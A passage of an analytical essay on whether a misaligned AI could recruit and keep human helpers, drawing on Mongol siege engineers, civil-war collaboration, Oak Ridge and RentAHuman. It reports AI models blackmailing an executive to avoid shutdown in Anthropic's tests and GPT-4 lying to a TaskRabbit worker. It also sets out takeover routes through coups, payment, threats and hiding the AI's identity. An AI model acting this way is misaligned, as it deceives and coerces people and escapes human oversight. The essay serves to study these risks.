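This matters for bargaining. Suppose the two sides again split evenly whatever a deal adds, a job is worth 100 to the AI, and the worker gets nothing without a deal. If replacing an expert who walked out took so long that the AI ended up with only 40, the deal would add 60, and the expert could hold out for 30. If the AI could coach another novice within a day and end up with 95, the novice could hold out for only 2.5. These made-up figures apply to refusal as well as pay, since the AI would lose 60 if the expert refused but only 5 if the novice did.

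A coached novice may also understand less of the plan. Participants on both teams in *Project Fetch* guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz about the robot's software, because it had to work things out for itself. Only eight people took part, and the teams never took the quiz. Still, somebody who designed a machine probably knows more about its purpose than somebody who just joined two of its parts.

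Recruits' ignorance is a disadvantage for the AI too. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often lack the knowledge to spot a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. An experienced builder would tell the client that a wall was going to fall down, but a novice might finish it without noticing the problem.

Experts would therefore keep some of their value, although it's hard to predict which skills will be hard to coach. Growing cells in the laboratory was thought to depend heavily on hands-on training, yet 55% of the people with only the internet managed it. Nearly everyone failed at other tasks. The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, so it didn't test whether a beginner could obtain them.

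People with trusted access are harder to replace than people with craft skills. An AI could explain to a stranger how to service a data centre's cooling system, but the operator would let only certain technicians near it. An explanation also couldn't give a stranger a bank officer's authority to approve a transfer or a soldier's keys to an armoury. If a plan depended on one of these people, the AI, like Kublai, would have to find a particular person with no ready substitute. Unlike the two engineers' skills, however, this access depends on permission that an employer could withdraw within hours.

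### Seizing power without helpers

Replaceable workers are a problem outside industry too, because societies have relied on nobody being able to seize power alone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes this argument about human plotters. It focuses mainly on the threat from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

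Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, so power remains spread through society. A few battalions have been enough for a coup, but only if they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. AI systems that could do all these jobs would remove the need for people's cooperation. A leader could have the systems built to obey one person, and a general strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work. After the coup, the leader could replace even the original supporters.

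Forethought describes two more dangers. AI systems might have secret loyalties and build them into the systems they help design, until some of those systems end up in the military. A small group might also have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to develop weapons, without any human workers who could expose the project. All of this assumes AI well beyond what existed in 2025, and the army scenario also assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers.

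The central argument also applies to an AI acting for itself. Refusal works as a check because a plotter, whether a general or an AI, needs cooperation. Once machines can do the soldiers' work, the soldiers' refusal would no longer stop either one. An AI might have an easier time than a general because its workforce could be copies of itself. The copies may not pursue the same goal in every situation, but they would start out with more in common than a general and his troops.

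Less carries over at the beginning of the plot. In Forethought's examples, leaders such as presidents and chief executives use the authority of their office to put obedient AI into the army or the civil service over other people's objections. They need the AI to supply labour. A misaligned AI could supply much of the labour itself, but it has no office or legal standing, so it would need a person with authority to install it.

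The two kinds of plot could also merge. Forethought mentions that people might stage a coup with an AI that only seems loyal to them, and stay in power until the AI takes it for itself. The plotters would be very useful recruits, because they could provide signatures, clearances and an army while believing that the AI served them. Forethought thinks people are less likely to try this with an AI that is obviously misaligned, so the AI would have to hide its aims from the people working most closely with it.

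Some of the report's remedies would work against both a human plotter and a misaligned AI, but others would not. The report recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, which is little use if training has failed to give the AI the intended goals. Buying military AI from several independent suppliers should help in both cases, as long as the suppliers' systems don't share the same fault.

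### The state of robots in late 2026

The check that Forethought describes would disappear completely only if machines could take over the physical work, and they can currently do only a fraction of it. The International Federation of Robotics reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories had a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year. Most of these robots do a narrow range of jobs, such as welding car bodies, in places that people have arranged around them, and can't go to another building to fix the plumbing.

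Humanoid robots might eventually do that sort of work, but there are few of them. About 7,000 were sold worldwide in 2025 (Reuters, 2026, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*), whereas factories installed roughly 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024 (Kitson, 2026, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*). Shipments quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). That would be about 28,000 a year, far below the million a month in *AI 2027*.

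Robots are getting better at coping with unfamiliar places. In September 2026 the American company Figure published tests of its humanoids in 30 homes they had never entered. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots, given the tasks of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, completed the whole task in 56% of trials. A version not trained on Figure's large collection of human behaviour did so in 9%.

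华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report on the tests, says the marking was strict, with a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety even once. But the robots had already learned these three tasks in other places. To get a damaged power station repaired, an AI would need machines that could handle jobs nobody had prepared them for, and a 44% failure rate would be much more serious in that work than in handling towels.

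Forecasts differ on how soon such machines will arrive. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved. Six months later the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that even the first profitable use of humanoids with minimal dexterity was more than ten years off. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, which is a reason to discount Huang's optimism somewhat. Investors may also have doubts. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that the robot maker Boston Dynamics shelved a stock-market listing and that Chinese regulators slowed a rush of other listings.

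### When the need for people would end

Kokotajlo expects human workers to fill the gap at first, coached through their phones as in *AI 2027*. In September 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that these workers could convert car factories to make robots, and that the robots would build more factories. He thinks a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks, since grass does. Grass shows that the laws of physics allow that kind of growth, but not that anyone, or any AI, could soon achieve it with steel and microchips. Kokotajlo himself expects growth to start more slowly.

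An AI would probably stop needing people in stages. The need for expert advice would end first, and for some tasks it has largely ended already. The AI would need people's legal standing as long as somebody could enforce the law against it. That need would end if the AI controlled the police and the courts, or if a government gave it what it needed.

An AI would probably need humans for physical labour longest. To replace them, machines would have to mine ore, make chips and keep power stations running, as well as repair each other. If machines could do everything except one essential job, the AI would still depend on the people who could do it, and those people might be in as strong a position as any master engineer. Cotra guesses that machines will be able to do all the essential jobs in five to ten years, while Lee guesses that they may never be able to.

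The comparison with captured engineers applies only while the AI lacks something that people have. A self-sufficient AI would have no reason to recruit anybody. An AI that waited for automated industry, as in Shulman's quieter scenario, might never recruit anyone the way the Mongols did. One that moved earlier would need people, but as its coaching and robots improved, it would need steadily fewer of them, and each could cause less trouble by leaving.

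## Did power over the engineers come before their service?

A misaligned AI that still needed even a few people would have to persuade them to work for it and keep them from leaving. The Mongols usually demanded service from craftsmen whose towns they had just captured. If the craftsmen served because they had already been conquered, critics of the comparison have a strong point, because an AI would have no such power over its first recruits.

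### Terms of service under the Mongols

Nomads who moved with their herds couldn't carry a workshop. Columbia University's *The Mongols' Mark on Global History* gives this as the reason the Mongols had no artisan class of their own and valued foreign craftsmen so highly. When Chinggis Khan attacked Samarkand in 1220, he told his soldiers not to harm the artisans. Craftsmen across the Mongol lands also got tax benefits and freedom from corvée, the unpaid labour that rulers demanded of other subjects. But the Mongols had already spared a captured metalworker's life before they offered him any of these benefits.

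The Mongols also moved people so far from home that anyone who wanted to leave would have had to cross a great deal of Mongol territory. Herat, in what is now western Afghanistan, submitted in 1221. According to *Visual Sources* (2023), a chapter on the art of the Mongol empire, the Mongols then transferred the head of the weavers' guild and a thousand weavers of gold brocade to Besh Baliq, north of the Tian Shan mountains and well over a thousand miles away. The artisans' quarters of the Mongol capital, Qaraqorum, housed metalsmiths, potters and weavers from as far apart as Tibet and Khwarazm, south of the Aral Sea.

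Force seems to have mattered less over time. Chinggis's son Ögödei sent the Herat silk weavers back to their homeland, which was safe because the Mongols ruled there too. *Visual Sources* finds little evidence that rulers still directly ordered workers to move after about 1260. Some artisans, such as the Persian potters who worked with local people in the Chinese porcelain town of Jingdezhen, may have migrated to supply new markets.

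These were mostly weavers and potters, and siege engineers may have fared better or worse. The thousand households that went west with Hülegü clearly moved as families, as did the two engineers of Xiangyang. Having his family nearby comforts a man far from home, but it also gives his employer someone to punish if he runs away. The chronicles don't record which the Mongols intended.

### Collaboration follows control

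Nobody can now count the engineers who served out of fear. Civil wars offer better evidence, because armies and rebels in dozens of them have sought help from people with good reasons to refuse. In the chapter *A Theory of Irregular War I* and the one after it, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) examines wars without front lines, in which fighters hide among civilians. He argues that the more firmly one side controls an area, the more the people there will collaborate with it. A side has full control where its troops and officials can move safely by day and by night. Collaboration here means what people do, whatever they privately think.

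The Maoist rebels of the Shining Path took control of Peru's Ené Valley in 1988 and posted forces on the routes in and out. The population "joined" them. When the army began to retake the valley in 1991, the same peasants joined militias to fight the rebels.

Kalyvas cites a study of court records that gives a rough breakdown of why people in wartime France joined the Milice, the militia that helped the pro-German Vichy government hunt the Resistance. Between a quarter and a third of its members joined to escape forced labour in Germany, and only about 5% out of conviction. Young men dodging the labour draft were more likely to end up in the Milice if they lived in a city, and in the Resistance if they lived in the countryside.

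The closest parallel to the weavers of Herat comes from Vietnam. During the war there, the South Vietnamese government and its American allies forced many villagers into camps on government-held land. Many of the villagers came to sympathise with the Vietcong, the communist rebels, because of the move, and the Vietcong had some organisers inside the camps. Yet the camps never became a security problem. Most of the refugees cooperated with the authorities, and the Vietcong sometimes bombed the camps. People can evidently hate a ruler who has uprooted them and still obey, so we can't tell from the brocade made at Besh Baliq what its weavers thought of the Mongols.

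Grievances alone seem to do little to make people rebel. In Mozambique, thousands of people joined the rebel group RENAMO because it let them destroy the new villages the government had moved them into, but they joined only after RENAMO had driven the army out of the area. New villages were just as unpopular in neighbouring Tanzania, but no armed group challenged the state there and no rebellion followed.

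This pattern probably has several causes. A side that controls an area can punish people who help its enemies, protect its own helpers from revenge, register the population and notice strangers. It can also deliver benefits, such as the lower rents that the Vietcong forced landlords to accept where they were strong. People who see it holding the area may conclude that it will win the war, and few want to be on the losing side. After some years, a boy who grows up there may join its army simply because that is what young men do.

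Kalyvas accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate, since an army may gain control of a district because people there already like it. In one example, rebels take a village through force, popularity or both, and the villagers help them more. The army then drives the rebels out, and the villagers start to help the army, even though they may have preferred the rebels. If the army stays long enough, the villagers' preferences may change too. On this account, popularity can matter a good deal at the start, but control matters more as the war goes on.

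Much of this evidence is anecdotal, and the statistical tests mostly concern a related prediction about killings. An armed group that wants to kill particular opponents, rather than bomb a whole village, needs someone to identify them. It should therefore do most of this killing where it has the upper hand but not complete control, because people there will inform and enemies remain. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) reviewed tests of this prediction, which held in the Greek Civil War and in Vietnam. For Vietnam, *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher 2009) used the American military's ratings of individual hamlets and found that the Vietcong killed selectively far more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in those they held completely or those that were contested or in government hands.

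Other wars fitted the model less well. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, right-wing paramilitaries could pick out their victims even in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled, because they got their information mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides. Israel could also target individuals in parts of the West Bank and Gaza that Palestinian factions largely controlled. The researchers who studied that conflict attributed this to Israel's much greater power and the quality of its information. In the Spanish Civil War, which had front lines, the first round of violence behind them was worst where left and right had been almost level in prewar elections, so old political rivalries mattered more than the model allows.

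The exceptions suggest that a party with very good information can frighten people in places it doesn't hold, and an AI might plausibly have such information. But the paramilitaries and the Israeli army also had armed men to send once they had someone's name.

The evidence is weaker for skilled work. Armed groups in these wars mostly wanted food, silence or the name of a neighbour, all of which a frightened person can supply. Fear doesn't ensure that an engineer will build a good catapult, which may be one reason the Mongols added tax breaks and privileges to a threat that would have kept most craftsmen in place by itself.

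### Recruiters who had no hold on their recruits

A ruler could hire a siege specialist from outside his own territory without conquering it first, as the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II did in 1452. Orban, a Hungarian who cast cannon, first offered his trade to the Byzantine emperor in Constantinople. According to the Greek historian Doukas, in *Decline and Fall of Byzantium to the Ottoman Turks* (1975), the emperor approved a miserable stipend, but Orban did not receive even that. He became desperate and left for Mehmed's court, where the sultan gave him generous amounts of food and clothing and asked whether he could make a gun big enough to break the city's walls. Orban said that he knew the walls exactly and could make the gun but couldn't guarantee to fire it, and Mehmed replied that he would see to the firing himself.

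The gun took three months to cast. In an article for HistoryNet, the writer Roger Crowley describes a barrel 27 feet long and 30 inches across, which 60 oxen and 200 men dragged 140 miles to Constantinople. The gun soon cracked, and the somewhat smaller guns from Orban's foundry did most of the damage to the walls. During the siege, a Hungarian delegation watched the gunners hit the same spot twice. One of the visitors, apparently without being paid, told them that placing their shots in a triangle instead would make a section of wall collapse.

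Doukas thought that Orban would have stayed with the emperor for a quarter of what Mehmed paid him. He was guessing at Orban's motives, and he loathed the sultan and was bitter about how the city had been lost. But the order of events is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that control comes before service. Mehmed had no power over Orban until Orban walked into his court, and he recruited him by paying him. The emperor lost Orban because bronze guns were too expensive for a nearly empty treasury.

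The story of Bousas is less clear-cut. The seventh-century Byzantine historian Theophylact Simocatta writes that the Avars, a steppe people who had settled in central Europe, captured this soldier near the fortress town of Appiaria in the 580s. Bousas asked the townspeople to ransom him, but they refused, supposedly at the urging of a man who was having an affair with his wife. Bousas then taught the Avars to build a siege engine, and they used it to take the town.

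Here the recruiter had power first, since the Avars could have killed their prisoner, Bousas, at any time. Yet he didn't offer them his skill at once, and he seems to have changed his mind because his own town abandoned him. Some historians doubt that the Avars learned about siege engines in this way. Even if Theophylact embellished the story, he expected his readers to believe that a man would help the enemy for that reason.

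Hernán Cortés is the most important of these cases for the argument about AI, because Kokotajlo uses him as a precedent. Cortés landed in 1519 with around 500 men, no territory and no permission. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. On the way to the Aztec capital he fought some local groups and allied with others, who resented Aztec rule. After the Aztecs drove him out in 1520, he took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city where people were already thinking of rebellion, and raised a wider revolt from there.

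*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk Kokotajlo gave later in 2020, described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The would-be ruler has to look like the claimant everyone else is about to accept. The ruler also has to beat rivals in battle, but can fight them one at a time, and each victory brings new allies for the next fight. In this account, control and collaboration grow together from a small beginning, much as they do in Kalyvas's village example. Cortés's first victories were small, but they showed potential allies that he was worth joining.

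Readers objected that disease explains much of the conquest. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and the Inca empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Francisco Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted part of the criticism and limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that limit after reading three long histories of the conquests. He also points to Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with a small force and local allies, without a plague to help him.

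The objection about disease somewhat weakens the claim that a small group can conquer an empire, but it matters much less to the question of who helped Cortés and why. He was already collecting allies on his first march inland, before smallpox spread, so disease can't have created the alliance, though it may well have decided whether the alliance won.

The allies' own politics probably explain more. A participant in the discussion of the talk points out that Mexico contained many mutually hostile peoples who were looking for partners against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status under Spanish rule and did better than most, so someone in Tlaxcala in 1520 could reasonably have expected some chance of decent treatment.

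For an AI, the equivalent would be people who feared or hated other people more than they feared the AI. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans in which only one side has AI advisers, that side wins, and the advisers end up in charge. The AIs would not need to hold conquered territory or hide that the advice came from them.

The Mongols' order of events was therefore common but not necessary. But Orban, Bousas and Cortés's allies could all count on some protection from the people they were turning against. Orban had moved to a court where the emperor couldn't reach him, Bousas was in the enemy's camp, and the Tlaxcalans had an army and a city of their own.

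### A recruit's choice

A simple comparison shows how pay, promises and threats can replace one another. Imagine an informed recruit who must either stay in the job or report it. The recruit stays if

w + qR − sP > B − rH

The left side is the value of staying and the right side is the value of leaving. The figures below are invented and in arbitrary units. The engineer's figures are the same as the AI recruit's except for B and r, to isolate the effect of control.

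| Symbol | Meaning | AI recruit | Captured engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | pay now | 3 | 3 |
| q | the recruit's belief that the recruiter will keep its promise | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R | promised reward | 10 | 10 |
| s | chance that the recruit's own authorities catch them | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| P | penalty if they do | 10 | 10 |
| B | value of reporting or escaping | 5 | 1 |
| r | chance that the recruiter can punish someone who leaves | unknown | 0.7 |
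| H | harm from that punishment | 20 | 20 |

For the AI's recruit, staying is worth 3 + 2 − 3 = 2. Leaving is worth 5 − 20r, which equals 2 when r is 0.15. So the recruit leaves if the chance of punishment is below 15% and stays if it is higher. With a harm as serious as 20, the AI would only need the recruit to believe that it could strike back about one time in six, which wouldn't require anything like a khan's power.

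For the engineer, leaving is worth 1 − 14 = −13, while staying is again worth 2. He would stay even without pay or a promised reward, because staying would then be worth −3. The gap between staying and leaving would be wider if his old rulers had fallen and could no longer punish him for serving their enemy. On these figures, the Mongols didn't need to pay anyone just to remain in camp, and the privileges they gave craftsmen look more like a way to get good work out of them.

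The same calculation shows why Orban is a hard case for the critics. Suppose r is zero, so that the AI can't punish anyone. Staying is worth w − 1 and leaving is worth 5, so the AI must pay more than 6, up from 3. If the recruit thinks the promise is worthless because of the commitment problem, the wage rises to just over 8. A recruiter with enough money could pay either wage. Mehmed also had no hold on Orban at the start, and hired him by outbidding a bankrupt emperor.

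Governments can change these figures too. If the authorities offered immunity and a reward for coming forward, and this raised B from 5 to 10, the AI's recruit would leave unless the chance of punishment was above 40%. Better detection also helps, since raising s from 0.3 to 0.6 would bring the threshold to 30%. But a government that punishes everyone who was ever involved, including those who report, might lower B. The townspeople of Appiaria similarly left Bousas with nothing to gain from loyalty.

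The weakest part of the exercise is B. A recruit who believed that the plan would kill their children might put the value of stopping it at 50. Leaving would then be worth at least 30 even if punishment were certain, so no threat in the table could keep that person from leaving. The figure for r is also hard to estimate, since it measures what the recruit believes, and a convincing bluff works as well as a real capacity to do harm. But a recruit may also reason that an AI gains little by hurting someone who has already reported it, which is the same weakness of threats that appears in the two-period game with Alice. The AI might still do it as a warning to its other recruits.

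### What an AI could offer or threaten

Paying people is the easier part for software. The philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems could use digital banking and cryptocurrencies to pool resources without a human government. He is writing about future AIs with broadly human abilities, but using a cryptocurrency wallet already requires only a secret key, and the network, unlike a bank, doesn't check whether a person holds the key.

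A chatbot has already come close to having its own money to hire people. In July 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X. That autumn, strangers created a joke cryptocurrency that the bot then promoted, and gifts of the coin made its wallet worth more than a million dollars on paper. People had given the bot enough to hire someone for years, but its developer, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet and could stop it from spending any of the money.

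Money also affects who applies. Kalyvas describes Jeremy Weinstein's argument that rich rebel groups attract opportunists looking for quick material gains, while poor ones have to rely on ideology or shared identity and so attract committed people. Evidence from Sierra Leone supports a version of this argument, although the theory mainly concerns how violently the groups behave. If it carries over to an AI, a rich AI would attract plenty of people like Orban, who left one employer because another paid better. The police could then try to outbid the AI, and they could also offer immunity, which the AI couldn't.

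Threats are harder to make without a body, but blackmail requires only a secret and a way to send a message. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests in which AI models ran a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was going to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The test was designed to leave it few other ways to save itself. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several models from other companies did so in most runs. Telling the model not to do such things reduced the rate but did not eliminate the behavior.

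The researchers had designed the scenario to encourage blackmail, and they knew of no deployed model that had behaved this way. Their tests also involved an AI trying to avoid replacement, not one trying to keep an accomplice at work for months. Still, they show that models of that generation could find a damaging secret in ordinary office email, work out whom it would hurt and write a usable threat, without anyone asking them to.

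Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, onwards never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Training evidently changed the behaviour, at least in the situations that the test covers. It's less clear how far the improvement extends, because newer models are also better at recognising a test. In the 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. Models can still write such threats, and the same training might not restrain a misaligned AI.

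Blackmail lets an AI threaten the harm H in the recruit's calculation without controlling territory, but that harm is usually smaller than death. If exposure would do the recruit 6 units of harm, where a Mongol commander could inflict 20, the chance of punishment has to exceed 50% before the recruit stays. An AI could raise that chance easily, since it can send an email from anywhere. But the victim can remove the threat by confessing first, and a person with no serious secrets can't be blackmailed this way. A recruit who has already broken the law for the AI is more vulnerable, because the AI can threaten to reveal that work.

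Cyberattacks might let an AI threaten a wider range of people. Goldstein imagines AIs using them to punish other AIs that refuse to cooperate. A cyberattack that emptied a person's savings or forged evidence against them would hurt even someone with nothing to hide. At least until it had robots, an AI would probably have to hire criminals to carry out physical violence, and it would need a way to control them too.

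Protection is the hardest thing for an AI to replace. In occupied Ukraine during the Second World War, many villagers who might have helped the Germans had no garrison nearby, and Kalyvas notes that occasional patrols weren't enough to shield them from partisan reprisals. An informed recruit would be similarly exposed to the police. An AI could warn of a raid or pay for a lawyer and a false passport, but it has nowhere like Mehmed's court, where the emperor's officials could not follow Orban. A friendly government could provide such a refuge, as Agent-4's host countries might in the AI Futures Project's scenario, but the AI would have to recruit that government first.

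## Do recruits know whom they serve?

A siege engineer at Xiangyang could see the army he worked for and the walls he had come to break, but an AI's recruit might see only a message, a delivery address and a payment. If the recruit takes the client for an ordinary company, the AI has no need to threaten or shelter anyone. The recruit would gain almost nothing by reporting the client instead of staying, so the wage only has to beat other jobs.

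But the recruits' ignorance also has drawbacks for the recruiter. 'Ala al-Din and Isma'il had a residence and military rank, and they stood to lose both if Kublai turned against them. An uninformed recruit has no such stake in the plan. They might tell friends about the strange client, hand their emails to the police if asked, or leave for slightly better pay. The AI also couldn't ask them for anything that looked wrong. It could order steel brackets or a land survey, but if it asked a technician to disable a power station's alarms, the technician would want to know why.

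A recruit can also know only part of the truth. Someone might know that the client is an AI without suspecting that it is misaligned, or realise that the job is criminal but assume that a human gang is behind it. A recruit could even know exactly who the employer is and have no idea what the work is for.

### Oak Ridge and Kuala Lumpur

That last kind of ignorance was common in the American wartime project to build an atomic bomb. By 1945 about 75,000 people lived in Oak Ridge, a town in Tennessee that the US Army had built to enrich uranium. In one of its plants, young women, many of them just out of high school, sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep needles within set limits. They were separating uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but most of them learned this only when news of the bombing became public.

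They did know that they were working for their own government in a war they wanted to win. Guards and billboards reminded them that the work was secret, and they had reason to think it was worthwhile. A sham company could ask its staff to sign a confidentiality agreement, as real companies do, but it couldn't rely on the kind of trust these workers had in their government.

Some jobs could be done just as well without knowing what they were for. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who ran the district, recalled a production race at Oak Ridge between the young women and a team of scientists using the same kind of machine. The women won because they had learned to follow the procedure, while the scientists kept stopping to investigate every small flicker of a dial.

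The physicist Richard Feynman, however, told a story about workers who did better once they knew what their work was for. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, the army had assigned technically gifted young soldiers to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman then got permission to explain the project to them. They began working nights, invented better methods and finished nine problems in the next three months. That was nine times the earlier rate, although some of the gain came from experience and from running several problems at once.

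Both stories are recollections by men who enjoyed telling them, but they are fairly consistent, since the women at Oak Ridge needed to be steady and the soldiers at Los Alamos needed to have ideas. A misaligned AI couldn't get the same burst of effort by telling its recruits the truth, which would horrify most of them, but it could invent a purpose, such as a secret medical project.

A false purpose can also make an odd request seem harmless. In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur, and he died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were filming a prank. They said men posing as producers had recruited them separately and paid them to practise similar pranks on strangers.

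Malaysian prosecutors charged the women with murder, arguing that they knew what they were doing. In 2019 they dropped the charge against Aisyah and accepted Huong's guilty plea to a lesser offence, so no court gave a final ruling on what either woman knew. Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia on the day of the killing. North Korea denied involvement.

If the women's account is true, the recruiters got them to kill someone in public without needing their loyalty afterwards. But the method took weeks of preparation and people who met the women in person, and the act lasted only a few seconds. In a longer job, a worker has more chances to notice that the story doesn't fit the work.

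### Hiring people through a screen

An AI might find it easier to hide its identity on a website where people already take small jobs from strangers. The best-known early example is a test by the Alignment Research Center, which OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. A worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, asked whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

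GPT-4 came up with the lie it told the worker, but the researchers had suggested hiring someone through TaskRabbit, though people often retell the story as if that were GPT-4's decision. A researcher also operated the site for GPT-4, which couldn't browse the web. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what an AI of that time would have done alone. It's somewhat better evidence about the worker, who suspected the truth, asked a direct question and then accepted the first plausible answer.

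Three years later, a website called RentAHuman offered to let AI agents search for people and pay them without a researcher in between. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that Alex Liteplo, a software engineer, built the site in a day and a half and launched it with Patricia Tani on 1 February 2026.

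Later that month, for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 of the site's public job listings. Software had posted 99 of them without opening the site's web pages. The site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted by software, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person, an AI or a simple script was hiring them.

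A programmatic post may not come from an autonomous AI, because a person can write a script or approve each message an AI drafts. The count could also be too low, since a program that used an ordinary web browser would look like a person. Some accounts did behave like software. One posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, and used three names, including "Claude".

Another set of listings paid people to telephone an organisation and check its opening hours. At least one gave an address for the answer that only the poster's own computer could reach, a mistake a person would probably have noticed. A worker could do this job without knowing whom it served, because a travel guide and a burglar might both want to know when a building closes, and the worker would hear the same request from either.

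Some listings looked less innocent because the posters wanted help with fraud, impersonating someone or getting around identity checks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 listings with only one mistake. The site apparently had nothing similar in use. The rules worked well partly because the posters had made little effort to disguise what they wanted. A more careful client could reword a request or split it up to avoid being flagged.

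These listings are a snapshot from a single day, less than three weeks after the launch, and more than half had been posted in the first few days. Very few led to paid work, since clients had filled fewer than 3% of the places they advertised. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked, sent proof and never heard back. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter also "didn't make a single cent".

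The German newspaper *Die Zeit* judged RentAHuman more harshly. According to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a summary by a company that sells AI tools, a researcher downloaded the site's records in February and found no completed bookings, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Mehta and Deshkumar's data include 37 listings marked as completed, which seems to conflict with the finding of no completed bookings, but 35 of those listings showed no worker hired. RentAHuman's first month therefore showed that software could advertise for people, but gave little evidence that it could get them to do anything.

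The site was still running in December 2026. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists it as a company with three staff, and the company's own description there mentions collecting data for AI and robotics firms and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. In July, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported that more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the platform's count. It also noted that the agents usually worked for a company or a developer. By early December the home page, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, claimed more than 787,000 profiles. If the two figures measure the same thing, growth had nearly stopped. Neither figure shows how many people had done a job and been paid.

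### Employees who know their manager is an AI

Some people have taken jobs from an AI that was open about being an AI. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. One of them, Felix Johnson, told reporters that AI recruitment scams had made him wary. After the interview he was "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised", according to Moneywise, and he took the job.

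Johnson was also relying on Andon Labs, which is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. People also made the final decision on dismissals. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Luna was still managing the shop in early December, when KQED sent a producer to meet it and its staff for *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026).

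These workers know that an AI manages them but have no reason to think it is misaligned, so they are not like informed recruits. The TaskRabbit worker in 2023 treated the idea of a robot client as a warning sign, but as more businesses let AI agents do their hiring, workers will have less reason to be suspicious when they learn that a client is an AI. A misaligned AI that wants to hire people might then be open about being an AI and lie only about whom it works for.

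Employees also notice things that people doing single tasks do not. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, the AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas pointed this out, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that the baristas then put the AI's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. The eggs were harmless, but an AI with something to hide would not want anyone to see all its orders, especially staff who might show them to others.

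### Who is guilty when the recruiter is an AI

Ignorance can protect a recruit in court as well as from their own conscience. Under the innocent agent principle, a person who commits the physical act of a crime without the knowledge or intention that the offence requires is not guilty of it, and the law holds the person who used them responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates this with an old English case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of the child's murder.

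The principle moves responsibility up to the person who planned the crime. It can't do this when an AI did the planning, because an AI can't have a guilty mind in law. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people through a freelance site to register a company and arrange meetings. The user never intended a crime and the developer didn't foresee one. That leaves the workers, who are guilty only if they knew enough about what they were doing.

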